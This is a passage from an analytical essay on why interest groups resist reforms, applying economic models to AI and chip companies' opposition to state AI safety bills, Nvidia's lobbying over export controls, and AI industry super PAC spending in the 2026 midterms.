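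Those 70 people can correct the mistake at the next vote by repealing the reform. But when voters reject a good reform, the mistake tends to last, because nobody tries the reform and so nobody finds out that they would have won. Fernandez and Rodrik call this asymmetry a bias towards the status quo.

They point to Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, where authoritarian governments opened their economies to trade against the wishes of business. Business later became the strongest defender of the new policies. The pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that uncertainty caused the early resistance. Businesses that had always expected to lose might have adapted after the reform and then defended the investments they had made.

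### Ciccone's objection

That kind of adaptation is central to Ciccone's *Resistance to Reform* (a 2001 working paper, published as a comment in 2004), which criticises an article of the same title. Ciccone argues that uncertainty can make a reform more likely to pass and to last.

He begins with a simpler case in which everyone has the same chance of winning. Suppose that 55 people would gain $10 each from a policy and 45 would lose $20 each. If people know in advance whether they will gain or lose, the policy passes by 55 votes to 45 and makes the group $350 poorer. If they don't know, each expects to lose $3.50, and they all vote against it. In this version of the model, uncertainty can stop a policy that lowers total income but never one that raises it, because everybody then expects to gain.

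Next, suppose that 60 people would lose $1 each and 40 would gain $10 each. If people knew in advance how they would fare, they would reject the policy. If they don't know, each expects to gain $3.40 and the policy passes. Fernandez and Rodrik's reasoning implies that the 60 losers will repeal it later. Ciccone replies that a reform changes what people do. If 15 of the 60 take up work that the policy rewards, they will want to keep it, and repeal fails by 55 votes to 45.

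Somebody who would have voted against a policy may defend it after adapting to it. Before the vote, a worker compares her old job at the old prices with a new job at the new prices, and she may prefer the old job. After the vote, the old prices are gone, so she compares both jobs at the new prices and moves to the new one. She would then lose out if voters brought the old prices back. A developer that would have preferred no audit law may likewise build a good testing team once the law passes, and repeal would then help rivals that have no such team.

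Ciccone also points out that workers can stay where they are if moving turns out to be too expensive. This limits their losses without limiting their gains, so some of them may welcome an uncertain reform.

The two accounts differ partly in whether anyone is certain to win from the start. In Fernandez and Rodrik's main example, 40 people are certain to win, which leaves poor odds for the other 60. In Ciccone's simple case, everyone has equal odds. Ciccone's case fits a rule adopted early, before companies know where they will stand, while Fernandez and Rodrik's fits a rule adopted when some companies already meet its standard.

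Uncertainty should matter least for the companies that a law targets directly. Nvidia, for example, knows that a ban on its Chinese sales would hurt it. The theory is more useful for start-ups, business customers and trade associations. An association of 100 software companies that sets its position by member vote closely resembles the model. It may oppose an audit requirement that 60 of its members would support a year after adoption.

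Opposition of this kind should be broad but weak, and it should shrink as companies learn their costs from a pilot or from another state's experience. If a group keeps fighting after learning that the rule costs it little, it has another reason to oppose the rule.

### Losers who fear for their power

The group may be defending its power. Economists had long explained resistance to new technology by pointing to people whose incomes it threatens. *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that this explanation is incomplete. The Luddites, skilled English weavers whom machines put out of work, lost a great deal but did not have the power to stop mechanisation. A group that can stop a new technology could do better by allowing it and taxing the proceeds, so it has no reason to block the technology unless it would also lose its power as a result.

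Their model has a monopolist who also controls the government, and a rival with a better technology. The monopolist can pay a cost *C* to keep the technology out. It holds on to power with probability *q* if it blocks and with a lower or equal probability *s* if it does not. Write *R* for the income that comes with power, *M* for the monopoly profit from the old technology, and *X* for the tax revenue that a monopolist still in power could collect from the rival. The monopolist blocks if:

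(*q* − *s*)*R* + *M* − *sX* > *C*

Suppose *R* is 100, *M* is 20, *X* is 30 and *C* is 5. If the monopolist is certain to keep power either way, the left side is 20 − 30 = −10, so the monopolist lets the rival in and taxes it. If the monopolist's chance of keeping power is 90 per cent when it blocks the rival and 60 per cent when it does not, the left side is 30 + 20 − 18 = 32, so the monopolist blocks. The technology is just as good in both cases, and the only difference is the threat to the monopolist's power.

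Paying a ruler to accept a beneficial change doesn't solve this problem. If he expects to stay in power, he needs no payment, because he can tax the gains himself. If he expects to lose power, he faces the commitment problem, because the change removes his means of enforcing any deal.

### Why insecure rulers block the most

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), Acemoglu and Robinson developed the idea into a model of rulers and citizens. In the model, rulers block a change that would benefit society because it makes their own removal more likely. Acemoglu and Robinson named this the political replacement effect.

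In each period, the ruler decides whether to adopt an innovation that raises output and costs nothing. The citizens then learn how costly it would be to replace the ruler and decide whether to do so. Any new ruler adopts the innovation. Whoever is in power at the end of the period collects taxes.

Three numbers determine what the ruler does. The innovation multiplies output by α. The ruler's entrenchment, µ, measures how costly he is to replace after he has adopted it. Adoption causes upheaval, so a ruler who blocks it is harder to remove, and the model multiplies his entrenchment by γ. The ruler's chances of staying in power are:

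- If he adopts: ½ + µ
- If he blocks: ½ + γµ − (α − 1)

Neither chance can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The last term is there because citizens can get the innovation by removing a ruler who blocks it, which makes them more willing to remove him. A ruler who adopts and survives has a larger economy to tax, so he compares α times his chance of surviving after adoption with his chance of surviving if he blocks. The table shows his choice if the innovation raises output by 10 per cent (α = 1.1) and γ is 3.

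| Entrenchment (µ) | Chance of survival if he adopts | Value of adopting | Chance of survival, and value, if he blocks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopt |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.66 | 0.70 | Block |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.77 | 1.00 | Block |
| 0.4 | 90% | 0.99 | 1.00 | Block |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopt |

A ruler with no entrenchment adopts because citizens would probably replace him if he refused. A fully entrenched ruler adopts because nothing can remove him. Rulers in between have an advantage they want to protect, but it is too small to make them feel safe. In this example, blocking is most attractive when µ is 0.2.

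Acemoglu and Robinson add that rulers block more often when power brings a large income that does not depend on the new technology, such as rents from feudal estates. They expect less blocking when workers are well educated, because the innovation then produces more to tax, and when there is a foreign military threat, because a backward country is easier to invade.

### The evidence from railways and reform

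Nineteenth-century landowning elites stood to lose money from industrialisation, but not all of them resisted it. The track lengths below come from Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier paper, and the last column follows their interpretation.

| Country | Railway track in 1850 | Position of the ruling elite |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14,518 km | Faced strong competition for office |
| Britain | 9,797 km | Securely entrenched |
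| Germany | 5,856 km | Securely entrenched after the 1850s |
| Austria-Hungary | 1,357 km | Powerful but insecure |
| Russia | 501 km | Powerful but insecure |

British landowners put up little resistance to industry, even though it eventually lowered land prices. They could rely on the House of Lords to protect them until after 1906. The Junkers, a class of German landowners, opposed factories in the east during the first half of the nineteenth century because they feared the spread of socialism. They became more favourable to industry after 1848, when an alliance with industrialists secured their position.

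Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Russia's finance minister complained that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel". The Russian government changed its policy after losing the Crimean War, and Japan's rulers began to industrialise after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. The changes in Russia and Japan both fit the prediction about foreign threats.

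The cases make the theory plausible, but they are a weak test of it. Russia was poorer than Britain and would probably have built fewer railways under any government. Germany had built almost 6,000 kilometres of track by 1850, when, by Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the Junkers were not yet secure. It is also hard to judge how safe a ruler felt without looking at what he did. Ottoman sultans might seem so well entrenched that they should have welcomed reform, but Acemoglu and Robinson reply that they were insecure. They cite Selim III, whose opponents deposed him in 1807 after he tried to modernise the army and the state. This is reasonable, but the theory is difficult to refute with history alone if its defenders can reclassify a ruler in this way.

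Leonida, Patti and Navarra (2012), in *Testing the political replacement effect*, found strong support for the theory in data on 102 countries from 1980 to 2005. According to Reason's *Why Economic Backwardness Persists*, they measured reform by an index of economic freedom, and political competition by a score from full autocracy to full democracy. Governments in the middle of the political range reformed less than those at either end. Countries at higher risk of international violence reformed more, as the theory predicts, but education had no strong relationship with reform, a result the theory does not predict.

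This is better evidence than a few national histories, because the same measure applies to every country. However, a democracy score is only a rough guide to how much a government fears losing power. Countries in the middle of the range may also have weak administrations or recent civil conflict, and either could delay reform even if the ruler did not fear losing power.

### Does the theory apply to AI?

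In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers block a technology, whereas opponents of AI safety measures often want to block a restraint on one. The model can still apply, because it covers any change that raises output, including new legal institutions, so a safety agency could be analyzed in the same way as a railway. But the model assumes that the change is beneficial and free, which people who oppose an AI rule often deny, so it can help explain why someone would block a good rule but can't show that a rule is good.

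In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, AI companies are mostly economic losers rather than rulers. They can't tax their rivals, citizens don't vote them out, and they need help from somebody with political power. The replacement effect therefore applies most directly to the politicians they lobby. A governor may ignore a company's $100 million loss but veto a bill that seems likely to make her lose the next election.

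For politicians, the effect can work in either direction. A governing party that relies on AI investment for economic growth may block limits on AI because it fears a slowdown would lose it votes. A government that fears mass unemployment, or AI companies powerful enough to challenge it, may support the same limits. Before using the theory, an analyst has to ask whether fast AI development or limits on it would put the incumbent in more danger. The effect of foreign threats could also reverse. They pushed the rulers of Russia and Japan to accept new technology, but today they might push a government to reject limits on AI.

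The argument about payment applies best to AI. Suppose a licensing law would cost a developer $50 million in fees and give an agency the power to stop its releases. The developer expects the agency's decisions to cost it another $30 million a year. A one-off grant of $60 million would cover the fees but only a small part of the later losses, and today's officials can't guarantee how their successors will use the power. If Congress offered states a role in enforcing federal AI law, state legislators would have the same reason to distrust the offer.

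The prediction that insecure rulers are the most likely to block change applies less well to companies, because customers changing suppliers is different from citizens replacing a ruler. By analogy, a developer with a huge lead might tolerate licensing and one with a narrow lead might resist it. But the developer with the narrow lead might instead welcome licensing if it kept newcomers out.

### A checklist

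An analyst can ask five questions about each party that would lose from a measure:

- **Size of loss:** How much would the party lose under the version likely to pass, and would a campaign cost less than it could save?
- **Number of losers:** Is there one party with a large enough loss to pay for a campaign alone? If not, do the losers share an investor or belong to an organisation that already lobbies?
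- **Certainty:** Does the party know that it would lose, or could a trial of the measure change its mind?
- **Power at stake:** Would the measure take away a decision that the party now controls, so that money today would not make up for losses later?
- **Access to a veto player:** Can the party reach somebody who is able to stop the measure, and would that person benefit politically from stopping it?

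Judged by most of these questions, Nvidia is likely to fight a permanent ban on its chip sales to China. The loss would be large and certain, the company could pay for a campaign alone, and its chief executive has already persuaded one administration to loosen the limits. A small start-up facing an audit requirement might lose a larger share of its income, but it may not know whether it can pass, and it probably doesn't know the governor. It is more likely to join a campaign begun by an investor or trade association than to start its own.

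## How AI and chip companies have fought safety rules

Between 2024 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois considered safety laws for frontier AI developers. The bills had similar aims and many of the same opponents, so comparing them gives a better idea of what companies resist than studying any one of them.

### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

State senator Scott Wiener's California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the June 2024 version of the bill. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm,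 and from 2028 it would have needed a certificate from an outside auditor. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors and updated the computing threshold.

Three trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill in the legislature. The blog Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google also opposed it, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator opposed the bill publicly, claiming that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Brookings, a think tank, rejected this reading because the relevant clause concerned perjury, which requires knowingly making a false statement.

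Wiener amended the bill in August. He said the changes addressed "core concerns from industry leaders", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists them on behalf of one of the groups that sponsored the bill:

- An existing agency took over the main tasks of the Frontier Model Division, which disappeared from the bill.
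- Developers no longer risked a perjury charge.
- The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care", a common standard in lawsuits, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning an existing model, meaning training it further, had no duties.

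Some amendments did not favour the companies. They required developers to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports, and allowed the attorney general to seek penalties against auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

The changes led Anthropic to tell Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms to the industry, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting duties (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI still opposed the bill, and *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) described staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley.

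The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Astral Codex Ten also cites a poll, whose wording both sides had agreed on, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25. But the opponents only needed to persuade Newsom. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that eight Democratic members of Congress had written to him in August that they feared for California's innovation economy.

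Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost rather than how people used them. He argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, while the bill would apply stringent standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

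Astral Codex Ten dismisses Newsom's stated reasons for the veto and blames wealthy investors. It names Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to fight the 2021 attempt to remove Newsom from office and who, it says, apparently lobbied against the bill. This suggests that some opponents had access to Newsom, but it doesn't show that they changed his mind. Better evidence of his motives is that he signed SB 53 in September 2025. That law also selects models by computing power and puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies, so his objection to regulating by size can't have been decisive. But it sets hardly any stringent standards, so his objection to those may have been.

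### SB 53 and the missing audit

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from experts, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53, which relied on disclosure. The largest developers would have to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but they could choose their own standards. Developers would also have to report serious incidents to the state.

In July 2025 an Assembly committee added independent audits despite objections from technology companies, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. By September the audits were gone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, they:

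- dropped the audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the bill covered
- ended whistleblower protection for contractors
- let companies keep risk assessments of models they use internally out of public view, as long as they gave the state a confidential summary

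The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association registered as "oppose unless amended", a position that invites a bill's author to negotiate. Anthropic supported the bill. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that OpenAI complained about regulation "stifling innovation", and argues that this complaint was even weaker once the bill no longer included audits.

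The committee's wording is unusually direct evidence that opposition changed a bill. But Wiener may have made some of the cuts to secure Governor Newsom's signature. Newsom had already vetoed one of his bills, and Wiener told the committee that he had worked intensively on the last amendments with stakeholders "including the administration", according to a hearing transcript from CalMatters. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a trade association's objections matter more when the governor might share them. The experts' report is a less likely cause of the missing audits, since it discussed independent evaluation as well as transparency.

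New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, also ended up close to the California law.

### How audits came back

Other California bills also lost their audit requirements, including one on companion chatbots and one on bias in health-care AI. By July 2026, California still had no law requiring an independent audit of an AI system, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

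The trade associations gave several reasons for resisting outside audits. In a coalition letter about a bill on automated decisions, TechNet (2025) said that companies could assess themselves, that audits would be a windfall for a handful of auditing firms, and that developers would risk exposing their secrets to competitors or foreign adversaries. In another letter, the associations called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said auditors needed professional standards, certification and a duty of confidentiality.

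Two California bills from 2025, both still before the legislature in mid-2026, tried to address the second set of objections. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a register of AI auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would create a seven-member commission to write standards for the auditors. Ignoring those standards would not by itself make a company liable. According to the AI Now Institute, an earlier version of SB 813 would have let companies use a safety certification to protect themselves from lawsuits.

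The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 813 unless amended, although the bill should have reduced the associations' opposition if the lack of standards had been their only concern. The Chamber argued that a seven-person commission could not have enough expertise to set standards for everything from hospitals to power grids, and noted that established standards organisations bring together thousands of experts over many years. It also objected that the bill did not say whether the commission had to follow the state's usual rule-making procedure. These are reasonable points about the commission's design, but a company that wanted to avoid audits altogether could make them too. The test is whether the Chamber would accept mandatory audits once a suitable body had written the standards.

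Illinois's SB 315 largely copies California's SB 53, but it also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year, without waiting for a separate body to write standards. The auditor can see all the material it needs and reports on whether the developer has complied with the law, and the developer publishes a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill. SB 315, SB 813 and AB 1405 have all since become law.

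### Did companies fight hardest for control?

If companies care more about control over their models than about compliance costs, the provisions that limit their decisions are likely to be dropped first. The table compares SB 1047 with the law California eventually passed.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost, or 30% for repeat violations | Fines of up to $1 million |
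| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down every copy they control | No duty |
| Release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Audits | An outside auditor checks compliance | No duty |
| Disclosure | Published safety protocol and audit reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Published safety framework and a report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days |
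| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing agencies |

SB 53 keeps disclosure requirements from SB 1047 but omits the release ban and the shutdown duty, the two provisions that most limited what developers could do with their own models. This fits the idea that companies fight hardest against rules that limit their control, although Wiener designed SB 53 around transparency after SB 1047 was vetoed, so nobody had to lobby to remove those provisions.

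The 13 later cuts to SB 53 fit the idea less well. Only two took power from public bodies. The attorney general lost the power to redefine who was covered, and cities and counties lost the power to regulate frontier models. Most of the others reduced costs or exempted certain companies, incidents or information. The cut in fines, for example, saved companies money without changing who makes decisions. SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company above its $500 million threshold.

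The history of audits is also hard to explain only by how much they threaten developers' control. Under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, developers needed an auditor's certificate to release a model. The audits proposed in SB 53 and required by the Illinois law end in a report, so they threaten developers' control much less. Yet this milder audit failed in California in 2025, then passed in Illinois a year later with support from two of the largest developers. The audit was much the same in both states, but the companies' positions, or at least OpenAI's, had changed.

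### The case against the bills

Some of the opponents' objections were valid. SB 1047 originally exempted a model if its developer could certify, before training it, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. Legislators agreed and removed the exemption, which made the bill stricter because every developer above the threshold now had to carry out risk assessments.

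It also argued that the shutdown duty, together with liability for what other people did with a model, would discourage developers from publishing open models. It said liability should fall on the user who intended the harm. Legislators limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls. The liability problem was harder to solve because a company can't withdraw a model it has published. A later amendment clarified that developers were responsible only for harm that their model had caused or materially enabled.

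Start-ups had a related worry. Dean Ball noted in Hyperdimensional that the $100 million threshold did not protect companies that fine-tuned an existing large model, and that the Frontier Model Division could lower the computing threshold for them at any time. The bill might eventually have covered almost any model for teaching or legal work. The August amendments addressed this objection with the $10 million minimum, which no agency could change. After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) still said that the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's place as the industry's global hub.

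Many opponents also said the bill was an attempt by large AI companies to entrench themselves. Astral Codex Ten replies that opposition from OpenAI, Meta and Google proves this wrong. Their opposition is good evidence against a plot by those three, but a rule can hurt the largest companies and still hurt their smaller rivals more. The bill's thresholds are a better answer to the charge, because few start-ups spend $100 million on training a model. The charge is more plausible when the rivals are companies just above the thresholds, which would have the same duties as Google and far less money to meet them.

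Competition with China is another common objection to safety rules. In submissions to the US government in 2025, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and Google said policy decisions would settle a global competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. Abiri argues that this belief is mistaken because a few months of extra speed gives little lasting advantage. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

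The same figures could support the opposite conclusion, since a country with a two per cent lead might lose it through a short delay. Which conclusion is right depends on whether a brief lead at the right moment would be decisive, and the figures don't show that. If Chinese developers had to follow the same rule, a company whose real concern is China should drop its objection, but TechNet's complaints about auditors' fees and trade secrets would still apply.

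### Why some companies support rules that cost them money

A company may support a costly rule because the rule hurts rivals more, because it prevents a worse law, or because the company believes the risk is real. As an example of the second motive, suppose a developer would prefer no audit law but expects three states to pass laws that would each cost it $20 million a year. It may support a federal law that costs it $40 million a year and replaces all three, because that would save it $20 million a year.

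The motives predict different behaviour:

| Motive | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Burden rivals | Lobby against exemptions for smaller competitors, and lose interest in a rule that costs every company the same share of revenue |
| Avoid a worse law | Offer support when a stricter bill is likely to pass, and withdraw it once the danger is over |
| Reduce a real risk | Support rules when no stricter law is likely, accept limits on its own releases, and take the same precautions without a law |

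Anthropic's position has changed several times. In March 2024 it said that some form of third-party testing would eventually be legally required, but that industry, government and academia first had to work out what to test for. A few months later it resisted SB 1047 until the bill was amended. The AI Now Institute describes even its later support as hedged, since Anthropic said it was not certain the benefits outweighed the costs. Anthropic then supported SB 53 and the Illinois audits. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside testing of powerful models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

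This last proposal is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid a worse law, because it went further than SB 53 or the Illinois bill. Anthropic would also lose some control over its own releases. But it could still have wanted to burden rivals, since a company with a large safety team might pass the tests sooner than others. Anthropic's accompanying plan is slight evidence against that motive, because it suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, which could make testing cheaper for smaller developers. It would be stronger evidence against it if Anthropic kept supporting the tests after one of them had delayed its own model and let a competitor's through.

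OpenAI's record fits the second motive better. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but fifteen months later, according to the AI Now Institute, he was lobbying against SB 1047. OpenAI complained about SB 53 in 2025, supported the Illinois bill in 2026 and called for mandatory federal rules that September. Its support grew as more states passed laws, as one would expect if it wanted a single set of rules, but it may also have become more worried as its models became more capable. One test is whether OpenAI would support a federal law that left stricter state laws in force.

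In the White House accord of September 2026, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to police themselves, but this is weaker evidence of their motives. A company faces no legal penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, so it can easily sign whether it fears a catastrophe or just wants to avoid legislation. Better evidence would be which signatories support a binding version of the same commitments, and what they do the first time a commitment delays a profitable release.

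### Nvidia and the chip controls

Nvidia has less to gain from supporting the rules that affect it most. US export controls on AI chips are mainly meant to keep advanced computing power from China's military. Some people also defend them on safety grounds, because a larger American lead would give developers more time to test their models before release. AI developers cite competition with China as a reason to avoid safety rules, but that competition is also the main reason to restrict Nvidia's sales.

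Nvidia has exerted influence mainly through direct access to the president. The policy writer Leicht argued in 2025 that the company had influence with the president because its business drives a sizable part of American economic and stock market growth, and because Jensen Huang had used that position to build relationships with political leaders. Leicht expected this influence to last even if the technology executives and investors in Trump's coalition lost power.

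The December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales to China fits this account, since it followed months of lobbying by Huang. But the administration had its own reason to favour exports, which it saw as a way to win market share for American technology. Leicht defends this approach because it gives other countries an alternative to Chinese AI, though that argument is stronger for sales to those countries than for sales to China itself. Given its interest in market share, the administration might have relaxed the controls with less lobbying, though perhaps not as soon or as far.

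The lobbying changed the policy but did not quickly produce sales. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. So neither the number of licences nor the number of chips sold reliably measures Nvidia's influence alone.

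Nvidia's lawyers also contacted Commerce Department agents who were investigating one of its major customers, according to a New York Times report cited by Lau and colleagues. The agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, for suspected chip smuggling. After the lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The sequence of events alone does not show that Nvidia influenced the decision to send the case there.

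Political opposition to the company grew in November 2026. Huang resigned over a scandal about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed its directors. Members of both parties then tried to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill, with support from the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. The Commerce Department had already issued an interim rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Huang was back by the day the department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

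Leicht's essay helps to explain why Nvidia's position weakened so quickly. He argued that the technology wing of Trump's coalition brought money and expertise but few voters, so it did best on issues that the public ignored. Export controls had been a good issue for it because their defenders, mostly national-security specialists, were out of favour with the administration. He similarly argued that Trump's adviser David Sacks attacked AI safety advocates more than he attacked politicians who wanted to protect jobs or children because no Republican senators identified with the safety movement, so attacking it started no fight inside the party. Once the scandal had drawn public attention to chip sales, members of Congress could gain by opposing Nvidia, and having an ally in the White House was no longer enough to protect the company. Nobody could have forecast the scandal from Nvidia's interests,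 though an analyst could have seen how much the company depended on one relationship.

Nvidia responded by looking for Democratic lobbyists and announcing that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify the location of its chips. This is what a company trying to avoid a stricter law would do. At the start of December, Huang was due to testify before House and Senate panels, and Congress had not yet decided which restrictions to put in the defence bill.

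## What election spending achieved in 2026

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, which decided control of Congress, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The donors copied the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily on earlier elections to keep regulation light. Unlike the crypto donors, they funded both supporters and opponents of regulation.

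### Two networks with opposite aims

The super PAC Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants one national framework for AI and supports candidates who oppose a patchwork of state laws, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that it had received $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders. OpenAI gave nothing, and said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that Brockman was acting in a personal capacity and that no outside group spoke for the company.

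Leading the Future mostly passes its money on to other super PACs. It gave $20 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Adding those transfers to the two groups' spending on adverts counts the same dollars twice.

Public First, led by former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, wants stricter AI rules. Its priorities include more public information about AI companies, export controls on chips, and opposition to federal override of state laws unless there is a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). The nonprofit Public First Action funds one super PAC for each party and a third that works with both.

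Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million and says that none of it may be used to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). That restriction matters less than it seems, because a large gift for public education frees the nonprofit to spend other donors' money on campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own.

### Why the adverts rarely mentioned AI

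Leading the Future paid for an advert in Utah that praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", and for another in Texas that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that Public First's super PACs also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience, and that adverts from both networks often didn't mention AI.

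An advert has to win votes, and most voters choose a candidate for reasons other than AI. Mentioning AI could also lose votes, because voters in both parties distrust it. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, commissioned the poll. The result may overstate the effect, because the sponsor wanted that answer and people often ignore who backed a candidate when they vote.

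The networks also don't need voters to know what the money is for. A politician who receives $1 million of help, or faces $1 million of attacks, will find out who paid and what they want. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, thinks Leading the Future set out to frighten lawmakers away from AI safety altogether. If she is right, the adverts were also aimed at perhaps a few thousand legislators, who would understand the warning whether the adverts were about AI or immigration.

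The final recipients of election money can be hard to trace. Leading the Future's network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, Campaign Legal Center said this hid which consultants and advertisers received the money. The network says its tactics are legal, and the commission has too few members to rule on the complaint.

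### The Bores primary

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act. He ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future had pledged millions to defeat him, and Public First supported him.

Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Sledge, working from FEC records, put the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was 42 per cent of what the two networks spent on primaries nationwide. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

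Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but that is poor evidence that its money caused the result. Nearly twice as much AI money supported Bores as opposed him. Lasher might have won if neither network had spent anything, and Bores might have lost by more without Public First.

The victory also had drawbacks for the winning side. By the end of June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days. Its organisers credited a backlash against attacks on candidates who favoured regulation (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Bores later said that the spending against him had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

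Some of the backlash came from inside OpenAI. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages about the dispute. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed staff the company's statement on political groups at the start of June, before the primary, but the protests grew after Bores lost. In September Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, having already given $25 million. He said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026).

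Leading the Future then lost its only named Democratic funder. Ron Conway, the investor who had apparently lobbied against SB 1047, said through a spokesperson in mid-October that he would not donate again.

### The results

The table uses Bloomberg's figures from the week of the election, with one correction for a race that was still open at the time.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
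| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 or 42 | 10 |
| Share who won | 85% or 88% | 59% |

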